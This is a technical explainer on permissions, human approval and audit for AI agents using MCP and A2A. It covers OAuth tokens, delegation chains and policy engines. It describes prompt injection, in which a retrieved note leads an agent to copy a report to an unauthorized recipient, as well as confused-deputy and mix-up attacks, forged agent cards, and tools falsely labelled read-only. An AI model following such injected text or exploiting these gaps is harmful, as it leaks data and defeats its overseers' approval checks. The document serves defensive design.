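# Approval controls for AI agents that work across software systems: permissions, human approval and audit trails

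## How agents carry work between systems, and where approval can be placed

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and making calls to other software to pursue a goal. Approval controls determine what the agent may read and change, and when it must wait for someone's approval. They include the agent's credentials, the rules that software applies to each of its calls, the prompts a user sees before a sensitive step, and the records an outsider can later use to work out who authorized what.

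These controls are fairly simple when an agent works inside one program, but much office work crosses several. An agent may read customer records in one system, draft a document from them, pass the draft to a second agent that another team runs, and write the result into a third system. Each system has its own accounts and rules, and the person who set the task may never look at the steps in between.

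Two open standards help agents work across systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application find and call tools and data that other systems offer. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another and receive the results. Anthropic released MCP as open source on November 25, 2024, and the project moved in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Google's A2A was published in April 2025 and donated to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and its version 1.0 was frozen on March 12, 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). In August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

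MCP's maintainers name each revision by its date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, set March 30, 2027 as the target for the next revision, with others to follow roughly every six months.

### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP separates the application a person uses from the systems it connects to. The application, called the host, runs the model and shows prompts to the user. An MCP server is a program that exposes a system's tools and data, such as those of a customer database or a mail account. The host contains a separate client for each server, which manages the connection to it.

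This division determines who can see what. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) keeps the full conversation with the host and says a server should receive only the context it needs and not see into other servers. The host also enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorization decisions. Suppose a host connects to a records server and a mail server. The operator of the records server can log that the agent read record 12, and the operator of the mail server can log a message to an outside address. Unless the company adds another system to connect them, those two facts are available together only in the host, so that is the only place where anyone can notice that the message contains record 12.

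### One tool call, from proposal to changed record

Take an agent that has finished a report and is about to file it. Suppose the document system's MCP server offers a tool with the name `file_report`. With the message formats in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the call runs like this:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and a schema for its arguments. The list may vary with the caller's credentials, so a server can leave out tools that the caller has no right to use.
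2. The host puts the descriptions before the model, and the model proposes a call: `file_report`, with a folder and the report's text as arguments. So far the proposal is only text inside the host.
3. The host decides what becomes of the proposal. It can pass the call on, refuse it, show it to the user and wait, or consult a policy engine, which is software outside the model that answers allow, deny or ask.
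4. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
5. The server checks the arguments and the caller's rights. If something is missing, such as a confirmation, it can return a result marked "input required", and the client then sends the original call again with the answer attached.
6. The document system writes the record. The server returns a result, the host hands it to the model, and the loop continues.

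An approval check can be placed in the host, before the request is sent, or in the server, before the operation runs. The host has the whole conversation, so it can show the user what the agent read before making the call. The server receives only the request, but its check applies to every client that connects to it, including clients in hosts that never show an approval prompt.

The July 2026 revision made it easier to add a third checkpoint, a gateway between host and server. HTTP requests must now carry the method and the tool's name in their headers, so the gateway can authorize a call without parsing its body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that reads only those headers can block every call to `file_report`, but it cannot single out confidential reports, because their contents are in the body.

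The same revision abolished sessions and made each request independent, so a server cannot take an earlier call on the same connection as evidence that the next one is permitted. When several calls concern one draft, the server can issue a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an argument. Under the specification, a server that authenticates its callers should not treat a handle as proof of access and should check the caller's rights to it on every call.

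Tool descriptions also call for some caution, because the server's developer writes them and the model relies on them to choose tools. Developers can add annotations about a tool's behavior, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If an approval prompt repeats an annotation that marks a tool as harmless, it shows the user the developer's unverified claim.

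### Handing a task to another agent

A tool call suits work that the caller can specify completely, while A2A is meant for less defined work, such as reviewing a draft. Ghumare summarizes the standard as four objects. An Agent Card is a file, normally at a fixed web address, that lists an agent's name, skills, network address and login requirements. A Task is the unit of work, with an identifier, a state and a history. A Message carries content between the two sides as text, raw data, links or structured fields. An Artifact is the task's output.

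Suppose the agent with the report needs a review. Its client fetches the reviewing agent's card and sends a Message containing the draft. The reviewing agent opens a Task and returns its identifier. The client can then check the Task's state at intervals, hold a connection open for updates, or register an address for notifications. The Task may pause for more input or new authorization before it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The reviewing agent returns the review as an Artifact. For a quick request, it may skip the Task and reply with a single Message.

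A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes MCP as the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools and databases, and A2A as the horizontal layer between agents. For approval, it matters more who chooses the operations. In a tool call, the caller names the operation and fills in its arguments, whereas in a task the caller describes a result and the other agent works out how to reach it. That agent often calls MCP servers of its own, and the caller can't see this work. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a principle called "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare and don't need to share their plans or how their tools work.

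A prompt in the first host can therefore show the user what is about to be sent to the reviewing agent and, later, what came back, but not the calls the reviewing agent makes in between. Whoever operates the reviewing agent controls those calls, so the first user has to rely on that operator's rules or keep sensitive material out of the Message.

Engineers at the cloud data company Eon moved three specialist agents behind A2A. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance for a second person to check the answer, though they would choose A2A again. This is one team's experience, but both gaps affect approval. A reviewing agent needs the asker's identity to limit its answer to what that person may see, and a person approving the answer needs to know what it is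 based on.

### A report for Alice

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November survey of the research, work through an example that shows where permissions change. A user asks an agent to prepare a report from approved records, have the draft reviewed, and deliver the reviewed result to a designated recipient. In a slightly longer version, a second agent does the review, the first agent files the finished report in a company system, and only an approved summary goes to Alice, the contact at a partner firm. The work then needs a separate permission at each of these points:

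| Step | Permission the agent needs | What that permission leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Read access to those records | Other records in the same database; copying the contents elsewhere |
| Analyze them with a hosted service (no disclosure if the work stays local) | Disclosure of the inputs to that service | Disclosure to any other service |
| Send the draft to the reviewing agent | Sharing the draft with that agent, for review | The reviewing agent passing it on |
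| File the report | Writing to that place in the company system | Changing or deleting other documents there |
| Send the summary to Alice | Release of that summary to that recipient, once approved | The full report; any further recipient |

Permission to read a record does not give an agent permission to send it. Zhou and Zhang state the general rule that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. The company can stop further reading by withdrawing access, but changing access rights will not retrieve a summary that has already reached Alice's inbox.

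Zhou and Zhang distinguish between the tools an agent can invoke and what it is authorized to do with them. This distinction is easy to lose in software because a host may be connected to a records server and a mail server at once. The agent can then read a file and email it out in two consecutive calls. Each call may pass the checks of the server that receives it, even if nobody ever decided that this file could go to that address.

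### Grant, permission and approval

A permission is a single allowed operation or access, such as reading one set of records. A grant is the part of a user's authority that the user gives an agent for a task, under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit yes, from a person or a designated reviewer, to a sensitive operation or to a wider grant. These definitions follow Zhou and Zhang, who add that organizational policy limits every grant.

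The user who wants the report may be able to read the whole customer database and send messages to anyone, but the agent's grant is much narrower. It lets the agent read the approved records, share the draft with one reviewing agent, file the result in one place, and send a summary to Alice only if someone has approved it. These permissions are set before the approval, which happens once there is a summary to read.

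How much an agent needs depends on how it goes about the task. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the same report. In the first, the agent works only with the approved records and keeps them in-house. In the second, it collects a broader set of data and passes all of it to an outside service for analysis. If both meet the user's standard of accuracy and completeness, the first does the job with less disclosure, even though every permission in the second may be indispensable to that plan. They write the condition with sets. Let $\Pi_q(g)$ be the plans that reach goal $g$ with at least quality $q$, let $A(\pi)$ be the permissions that plan $\pi$ requires, and let $G$ be the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan

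$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G.$$

If the search finds no such plan, the system can propose a wider grant, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify. A system that asks without searching first would tell the approver that the report needs access to the broader dataset, when only one way of writing the report needs it. Even when a plan meets the condition, actions within the grant may still need approval. For example, sending the summary to Alice is within $G$, but the system must wait for approval because the grant requires it.

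Suppose the workflow allows the reviewing agent to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether the draft may leave the company. Zhou and Zhang point out that such an answer carries very little information but can still determine whether confidential data goes out. Restricting the answer's format doesn't establish that the agent had authority to decide. If the user or the company has designated the agent to approve releases, its "yes" is an approval. Otherwise it is an opinion about the draft, and a person still has to decide.

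### Instructions from the wrong source

The agent reads much text that neither the user nor the company's management wrote. Zhou and Zhang contrast two examples. A trusted company directory identifies Alice as the partner contact whom the grant permits, which settles a choice the user had already authorized. A retrieved document contains a request to copy the report to Bob as well, which would add a recipient that nobody with authority over the grant has approved.

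An agent that copies Bob in has been misled by prompt injection, in which a model follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Agents are vulnerable to this because of how language models take input. In conventional software, a programmer fixes the sequence of operations in code and keeps it separate from the data. An agent works out its next operation from natural-language context that contains both the user's instructions and the contents of retrieved documents. The injected text can look like ordinary office writing, such as a note asking for a colleague to be copied in. Even a person who wrote that note in good faith would have no authority to widen the agent's permissions.

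Agents sometimes need to follow instructions in a retrieved document, such as when a user tells an agent to work through a manager's task list, so a blanket rule against doing so would go too far. Zhou and Zhang allow it if the workflow authorizes it in advance and within a bounded set of actions. The system then has to track where each piece of text came from and what the agent may do on that source's instructions.

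Prompt injection is one route into an older computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which a party with fewer rights gets a program with broad rights to use them on that party's behalf. Whoever wrote the line about Bob may have no access to the company's records or its mail account, but the agent has access to both. If the agent follows the line, the writer has in effect used the agent's rights. A check on the agent's identity would not catch this, because the request does come from the agent that the user authorized.

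The deputy need not contain a language model. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an MCP server that forwards requests to another company's service and uses the same identity there for all its clients. If a user has approved that shared identity before, the old consent may also give access to a client the user never approved. The prescribed remedy is to have the user approve each client separately, rather than only the forwarding server. The server must keep a register of the clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. Its consent page must name the client, list the access requested and show the address that will receive the access tokens, which are the credentials for the service.

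### What MCP leaves to the host

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* pages recommend always having a human in the loop who can deny tool calls. Applications should make clear which tools the model can use, show the user a call's inputs before sending them to the server, and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. These are only recommendations, and the pages let developers choose the form of user interaction.

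The wording is stricter in the overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, where hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool and must not transmit resource data elsewhere without consent. However, the overview follows the usual internet-standards convention that "must" is binding only in capitals, and both of these sentences use lower case. A few lines later, the overview acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and advises implementers to build robust consent flows themselves. The first revision, Model Context Protocol (2024), already contained that acknowledgement.

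A `tools/call` request must include the tool's name and metadata giving the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, but no required field records whether a person saw the call. A request that a user reviewed can therefore be identical, when it reaches the server, to one that the host sent unattended. The server can ask the user a question during a call, but if it uses a form, the host displays the form and the client returns the answer, so the server again relies on the host.

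Using MCP therefore does not guarantee that a person will approve the summary before it goes to Alice. A company that wants this guarantee has to either choose a host that reliably prompts for approval and that its staff cannot set to approve automatically, or put the check at the mail server or a gateway in front of it and make sure the agent has no other way to send mail.

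## Credentials that say who the agent is and whom it acts for

The mail server receives only the agent's request and the credential attached to it, so a check there can use nothing else. For an MCP server on the web, the credential is usually an access token, a string the client sends with every request. MCP takes its procedure for obtaining tokens from OAuth, the standard behind the web pages that ask whether an app may use your account. OAuth lets a person give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password.

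OAuth has four roles. The resource owner is the user whose access is requested. The client is the program that requests it, which in MCP is the client inside the host. The resource server is the MCP server, which accepts tokens issued by the authorization server. The authorization server logs the user in and asks for consent before issuing a token. It may belong to the MCP server's operator or be a separate service.

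### From first contact to a token

Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a host that has never used the company's records server goes through these steps:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with the HTTP status 401. A header in the refusal can give the address of a metadata document and the scopes that the request needs, such as `records:read`. A scope is a label in a token that names a broad class of permitted operations.
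2. The client fetches the document, which lists the authorization servers that the records server accepts. If the header gave no address, the client tries standard locations on the server.
3. The client fetches a second document, which describes the authorization server. It checks that the issuer name in the document is identical to the one it used to build the document's address, and it keeps that name for step 6.
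4. The client generates a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains the client's ID, the scopes it wants, a hash of the secret, and a `resource` parameter with the records server's address.
5. The user logs in and consents.
6. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code. It should also include its own issuer name, in a parameter called `iss`, which the client compares with the name from step 3.
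7. The client sends the authorization server the code, the secret itself and the `resource` parameter again, and receives an access token.
8. The client repeats its original request with the token. The records server checks that the token is valid and intended for it, and then answers.

Someone who intercepts the code as it passes through the browser cannot exchange it for a token, because only the original client has the secret that matches the hash. This technique is called PKCE. MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not show support for it.

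The `resource` parameter ties the token to one server. Without it, the operator of one MCP server could take a token sent by a client and use it at another server that trusts the same authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires every MCP server to reject tokens that were not issued for it. A server also must not pass the client's token on. If the records server needs data from a storage service behind it, it must obtain a separate token for that service. The binding works only if the authorization server supports it, but clients must send the parameter either way.

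The issuer checks address a different risk, which can arise when one host connects to many MCP servers that rely on different authorization servers. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) attributes most of the revision's authorization changes to the need to keep those relationships separate. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one of the authorization servers tries to make the client send it a code that an honest server issued. The check in step 3 stops the attacker from using the honest server's name. For example, the client must reject a document at `attacker.example` that names `honest.example` as its issuer (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Server Discovery*, 2026). The check in step 6 catches a code that came from a different server than the client expected, before the client sends it anywhere.

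The second check still has a gap. The client must reject a response that lacks an `iss` value if the authorization server's metadata indicates that the server sends one. Otherwise, the client proceeds without this protection. MCP's maintainers expect a future revision to require authorization servers to include `iss`.

### When the token does not cover the next step

A client should begin with only the scopes it needs, so an agent may lack a permission it needs later in a task. If its token lets it read templates in the document system but not file the report there, the server should respond with the status 403, the error `insufficient_scope` and the name of the missing scope, perhaps `documents:write`. The client then requests a broader token from the authorization server, with the user's consent if the server requires it, and repeats the call. This is called step-up authorization in the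 specification, under which clients should limit their retries.

When the client asks for the broader token, it combines the new scope with all those it requested before, to keep the permissions it still needs. The token therefore tends to accumulate permissions during a long task. The flow has no step for giving up `documents:write` once the agent has filed the report.

A user who consents to a step-up approves a wider grant, but may see only the scope's label and not the report or the folder. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that OAuth captures consent once, while the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. The protocol can establish that the wider grant is valid, but the host, or whoever reviews the request, must judge whether the agent had a good reason to ask for it.

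### Authorization remains optional

Authorization remains optional for MCP servers in the July 2026 revision, and servers on the web that support it "should" follow the procedure. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages through standard input and output should not follow it. They take credentials from their environment, so their access depends on the keys someone has stored there.

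The US National Security Agency's security guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those with it often fail to distinguish between permission to create, read, update and delete. The agency also criticized the core specification for not mandating rules for token expiry and replacement. The July revision of the specification addresses part of this criticism. A server must now answer an expired token with a 401 error, and authorization servers must regularly replace the refresh tokens of clients that cannot keep a secret, such as desktop programs. (A refresh token lets a client obtain new access tokens without another login.) The revision still only recommends short lifetimes for access tokens.

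A company that knows a system "supports MCP" still knows very little about who can use it. Someone has to check whether each server requires a token and what it does with the token's scopes.

### How an unfamiliar client identifies itself

To get the client ID used in step 4, a developer traditionally registers the client with an authorization server in advance. That works for a host and a server from the same company, but Model Context Protocol's maintainers concluded that it is impossible to register every client with every authorization server. An earlier fix, Dynamic Client Registration, had the client register itself automatically on first contact. Authorization servers then had to store a record for every client that registered, and the July revision deprecated the method.

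Its replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, a small file that the developer publishes online. The file's web address becomes the client's ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the file to contain the ID, the program's name and its redirect addresses, where the authorization server may send the user's browser after consent. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside exactly matches the file's address, and checks the redirect address in the request against the list. It can then show the program's name on the consent page.

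Comparing redirect addresses makes impersonation harder. An impostor can copy the ID of a well-known host so that the consent page shows the familiar name, but the code goes only to an address on the real host's list, so an impostor elsewhere on the web never receives it. The protection is weaker for desktop programs because their lists contain `localhost` addresses, which point to the user's own machine, where another program could be listening. According to the security pages, metadata documents cannot prevent this by themselves. Authorization servers must display the redirect address's hostname during authorization and should add a warning if a client uses only `localhost`.

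Trust in such a document comes from control of a web domain, and an authorization server may accept only certain domains. Dissanayaka notes that the document identifies the software, not the particular agent. If the same host runs one agent that prepares the report and another that tidies mailboxes, both can present the same client ID. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) defines the underlying format. In July it was still an Internet-Draft, a working document at the body that standardizes internet protocols.

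### When the employer decides instead of the user

In the standard flow, each employee consents to each server separately. In an office with 30 MCP servers, every new employee would go through 30 consent pages, and the security team would have little control over the result. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in to their work accounts. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the extension had reached stable status.

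Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange. The employee logs in to the host with a work account, and the client keeps the resulting proof of identity. When the agent needs the records server, the client sends that proof to the identity provider, which checks the company's policy on groups, roles and other conditions. If the policy allows access, the provider returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant). The client presents the statement to the records server's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token, without the employee seeing a consent page for the records server.

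In its announcement, Model Context Protocol named Okta as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic had built the extension into Claude, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code had added support, and the first servers included those of Asana, Atlassian, Figma and Linear. According to the announcement, employees are also less likely to link a personal account to a work tool and move company data into that account by mistake, because they no longer choose an account when they connect.

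With this arrangement, employees see fewer prompts, and administrators can enforce one policy and review one record of access decisions. But the policy grants access based on the employee's role rather than the task. An analyst's host may be connected to the whole customer database and the mail system from the first login, even though the report requires only a few approved records and one message to Alice. The company still needs another way to limit that access for each task.

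According to the extension's documentation, withdrawing an employee's access at the identity provider takes effect immediately across all clients. That seems optimistic, because in the published flow the client does not contact the identity provider on each call. A token the client already holds could keep working until it expires, unless the withdrawal also reaches the MCP server or its authorization server. Developers should also check the guide's instructions against the current revision. The guide has clients declare support for the extension in an `initialize` request, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists among the parts removed in July. Clients now state their capabilities in every request.

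### Naming each agent in a chain

So far there has been one user and one client, but the reviewing agent adds another party. If it needs to look up a figure in the approved records, its request should identify both the agent and the user it is acting for, who ordered the report. Eon's engineers found that A2A didn't transmit which user an agent was acting for.

OAuth has had a partial answer since 2020. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, describe how a program can present one token to an authorization server and receive another for the next service. The new token can work by impersonation, in which case the service sees only the user, or by delegation, in which case it sees the user and the program acting for the user. Delegation uses a field called `act`, for "actor", and one `act` can sit inside another:

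```json
{
  "sub": "analyst@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reviewing-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "report-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` identifies the user. The first `act` identifies the current actor, here the reviewing agent, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the agent that passed the work along. The `client_id` field may identify the registered software. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft that would standardize these fields, distinguishes the registered client, the person who grants authorization and the actor that uses it, so that services do not have to infer one from another.

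*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors in a chain in this form are informational only, and that the standard gives no method for preserving and validating the path over several exchanges. The records server bases its decision on the user and the current actor. It cannot rely on the inner entry to establish that the report agent was involved, or that no other agent was. The draft proposes six ways to fill this gap, which differ, among other things, in how much of the chain they reveal to each service.

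### Tokens that can only become narrower

Even a fully verified chain of names would not limit what each agent can do. The report agent could hand the reviewing agent all of its authority, and the chain would accurately record the handover. According to *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), an August draft, existing OAuth mechanisms do not guarantee end to end that each handover can only narrow the authority, that a service can check the entire chain, or that the conditions of the original delegation are passed along the chain.

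*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. The holder can derive a new token from it without contacting the authorization server, but only one with equal or narrower authority. In the running example, the report agent might hold a token for reading the approved records and sending mail to Alice's address. It could then give the reviewing agent a derived token that allows only reading those records, expires in an hour and permits no further delegation. If the reviewing agent tries to derive a token that adds the mail tool, any service that checks the chain, such as the records server, will reject the new token because it grants more authority than its parent.

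The idea is older than AI agents. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a similar draft from September, discusses two predecessors, macaroons and Biscuit. Macaroons rely on a shared secret, so every service that can check a token can also make one. Biscuit avoids this, but its own data format and built-in rule engine make it harder to combine with OAuth. The September draft is intended to converge with Niyikiza's, but for now a company that wants such tokens has to pick an unfinished design.

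Checking an agent's credentials seems to add little delay. *AIP* (2026) describes a working system that combines identity, narrowing authority and a record of each handover in one token, for use with both MCP and A2A. In an MCP deployment it added 0.22 milliseconds compared with no authentication, and in a test with several agents it added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. The developers had not compared it with a real OAuth 2.1 setup or tried it on production work between organizations. Complexity may be a bigger obstacle than delay. *InterSAGE* (2026), which presents a competing design, points out that each AIP token can carry rules that the receiving service has to evaluate with a rule engine at every handover.

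These schemes also have limits that better cryptography will not remove. They guarantee that a derived token is no broader than its parent, but if the first token was too broad for the task, every token derived from it may be too. In some research systems, a model chooses the initial scopes by matching them to the task description, and it can choose badly. Narrowing also applies to each token separately. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Those two agents can buy two items in total without either exceeding its own limit.

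### Signed cards, badges and what they prove

Before the report agent sends a draft to the reviewing agent, it needs some assurance that it has found the right one. In A2A, it relies on the reviewing agent's Agent Card, a file that includes the agent's address and login requirements. Anyone who can replace that file can redirect the draft to another address or remove the login requirement. The publisher can sign the card so that such changes can be detected. The signature covers a standardized form of the text, with the fields in a fixed order, so it remains valid if only the spacing between fields changes.

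Signing protects against forged cards only if one side signs its card and the other verifies the signature. In AG2, a framework for building agents, these are separate steps, and both are opt-in, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. A client that never checks signatures will still accept a forged card.

AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent identity and discovery, adds an agent badge, a signed credential that contains the agent's definition. For an A2A agent, that definition can be the Agent Card itself. The badge links the card to an identifier for the agent and to an issuer that vouches for it, whereas the card's signature lets a client confirm that the card came from the domain it claims. A company can derive the identifier from the agent's registration with its own identity provider. A partner company can then look up the keys and verify the badge without a prior arrangement. This is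 useful when a reviewing agent is outside the company and unknown to its identity provider.

Neither one settles whether the reviewing agent should receive the draft. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* states that a verified badge establishes provenance and that trusting its issuer is a separate policy decision. A badge can show that a partner firm published the agent, but the company still has to decide whether that firm may see the draft. A valid badge also doesn't show how good the agent's reviews are.

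*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, makes the same distinction for tool calls. The service has to identify the agent that sent a request and also establish whose authority the agent is using, for which task and within what limits. AGNTCY's developers are working on an authorization object tied to a single task, but they do not issue one yet.

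### A valid credential for the wrong message

A system can also lose the limits even when all its parts work correctly. Zhou and Zhang show this with the summary for Alice, which they call *S*. The user permits the agent to send *S* to Alice, and the company's software correctly records the content and the recipient in a structured policy. The software then requests a credential for the mail service, whose only suitable permission is "send mail".

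Now the agent tries to send the summary to Bob, perhaps because of the line it read in a retrieved document. The mail service checks that the token is genuine, unexpired, intended for the mail service, and includes permission to send mail. The token passes, so the message goes out. The mail service has made no error. The restriction about Alice was lost when the software turned the policy into a token, so the mail service can't recover it by checking the token.

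Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, which is to send *S* to Alice. $M(P)$ is all the credentials and system-enforced rules that the company uses to implement $P$. $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ is the set of effects that those controls allow, whether or not the agent ever causes them. If the only control is a "send mail" token, this set includes every message that the account could send to anyone.

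The mail service uses addresses and attachments, while the policy refers to Alice and *S*. The function $\alpha$ translates the service's terms into the policy's, so a request with Bob's address and a certain file becomes "send *S* to Bob". $[\![P]\!]$ is the set of effects that the policy permits, and $\subseteq$ means that everything on the left must also be on the right. "Send *S* to Bob" is only on the left, so the implementation fails the condition even if the agent never writes to Bob.

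The condition rules out forbidden messages but doesn't require the mail service to send permitted ones, so a service that blocked every message would satisfy it and make the agent useless for this task. The condition is also defined relative to $P$, so checking it cannot reveal that the user approved the wrong policy. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing the user the limits clearly at approval and recording the version shown, so that later checks enforce the same limits.

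Software can test the condition automatically only if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are in a sufficiently simple formal language, the agent has no route around the controls, and $\alpha$ doesn't miss any possible effect. Effects are easy to miss with email. If the address `partner-team@partner.example` forwards to both Alice and Bob but $\alpha$ records only Alice, the test will pass a message that also reaches Bob. A tool's effects can also change while its name and arguments stay the same, for example if it starts forwarding its data to an outside service.

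The missing restriction can be added back in several places. The token itself could list the permitted recipient, as in Niyikiza's design, provided that the mail service reads and enforces that field. An MCP server could also require a separate scope for each recipient, since MCP allows servers to determine the required scope from a call's arguments. Alternatively, a policy engine can check the message before it reaches the mail service. Another option is to keep the broad credential away from the agent. In SUDP, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credential and carries out only the matching operation.

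The MCP server for GitHub, where developers store code in public and private repositories, had a similar problem. According to the NSA, users gave the server's tools blanket access to act on their behalf, so the tools could read and write in all of a user's repositories when a task might have needed only one. This allowed malicious or compromised tools to read sensitive content in private repositories and publish it in public ones without the user's explicit awareness. The NSA lists the case among risks "identified and/or exploited" in real deployments but does not report how often it led to leaks.

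The checks from the start of this section would not have helped. The token could have passed them all, with the right client obtaining it from the right authorization server and using it only at the GitHub server, because the private and public repositories were both there. A token limited to named repositories would have kept the tools out of the others. But if a task has to read a private repository and write to a public one, the token must cover both, and the company then needs a control that tracks data from one to the other.

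## Rules that allow, refuse or ask about each call

A token that lets an agent send mail does not limit who receives the mail or what it contains. A policy engine can add those limits by checking every call before it runs. Because the engine runs outside the model, text that the agent reads can influence which call it proposes but cannot change the rules. The engine evaluates the requester's identity, the tool, its arguments and the context, such as the current task, then returns allow, deny or ask. "Ask" means the host, gateway or server that queried the engine must hold the call until someone with the authority to approve it decides.

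### A small policy for the report

Suppose the company writes these rules for the report to Alice, in a simplified notation:

```yaml
user: analyst@company.example
agent: report-agent
default: deny
rules:
  - tool: read_record
    when: record in task.approved_records
    answer: allow
  - tool: file_report
    when: folder == "partner-reports"
    answer: allow
  - tool: send_mail
    when: recipients == ["alice@partner.example"]
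          and attachment == task.summary
    answer: ask
```

The agent first calls `read_record` for record 12, which is on the task's approved list, so the engine allows the call without prompting anyone. Later the agent calls `send_mail` with the summary attached and Alice as the only recipient. This call matches the third rule, so the engine asks for approval. The agent then reads a document containing a request to send Bob a copy, and it proposes the same message with Bob's address added. The recipients no longer match the list in the third rule and no other rule covers the call, so the engine denies it by default.

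The company could have made the engine ask about unknown recipients instead. A busy analyst would then see a prompt with two addresses and might approve it out of habit. Under the stricter rule, Bob can receive the summary only if someone with authority over the grant first widens the policy. Progent, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, likewise checks policy conditions on each tool call and separately requires approval for any expansion of the policy.

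The mail rule still doesn't cover the body of the message, so the agent could attach the right summary and paste the full report above it. A longer rule could prevent this, but a narrower tool is simpler. If the company offers the agent `send_summary`, which takes only a document and a recipient as arguments, there is no free text to check.

Few users would write such rules by hand for every task, so several systems try to spare them the work. ShieldAgent extracts rules from a company's policy documents. Conseca derives a policy for each task from context that someone has marked as trusted, so that retrieved documents cannot contribute to the rules. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes any call those rules do not approve to an assistant that can consult the user. Zhou and Zhang caution that rules translated from ordinary language are correct only if the translation preserves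 the intended restriction.

### When the inputs are wrong

A policy engine can apply its rules correctly and still make the wrong decision if the documents are mislabeled. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that controls which company documents reach an agent. Connectors fetch the documents and label each one with the roles that may read it. In the first evaluation, the sales connector had no folder limit, so it served the whole repository and labeled everything as readable by sales staff. An agent working for a sales representative received personnel or finance content in 38 of 47 queries, and every permission check passed.

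An earlier test of the engine alone had found no errors in seven cases, because the test supplied correct labels. Once Mouzouni limited each connector to its own folder, the leaks stopped. The corpus had only eight synthetic documents, so we can't tell from the 38 queries how common such leaks are in companies. The policy for Alice's report could contain the same mistake. If someone puts a confidential record on the approved list, the engine will allow the agent to read it.

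The model writes the arguments of a call, so a rule should not trust all of them equally. It can rely on an argument that determines what the call does, because if the agent enters Alice's address, the mail goes to Alice. An argument that only explains the call, such as a case number or a stated purpose, is the agent's own claim, and a rule that relies on it should compare it with a record that the agent cannot edit.

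### MCP's four hints

The sample policy names tools that the company already knows. When a user connects an unfamiliar MCP server, the host has to decide whether to prompt for tools that no rule covers. MCP lets servers describe each tool's behavior with four optional hints. A March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol gives their defaults and an example of what a client might do with each:

| Hint | What it states when true | Default | Example of client behavior when true |
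|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, beyond adding to it | true | Show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

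By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints modifies things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and connects to outside systems. Many servers shipped without hints, and clients varied in how strictly they applied these defaults.

The protocol does not check these hints, so a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files with it. That false label removes the prompt that might have stopped the deletion, whereas falsely marking a tool as destructive only leads to an unnecessary prompt. A hint from an untrusted server therefore cannot justify skipping a confirmation. The documentation for MCP's C# software kit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

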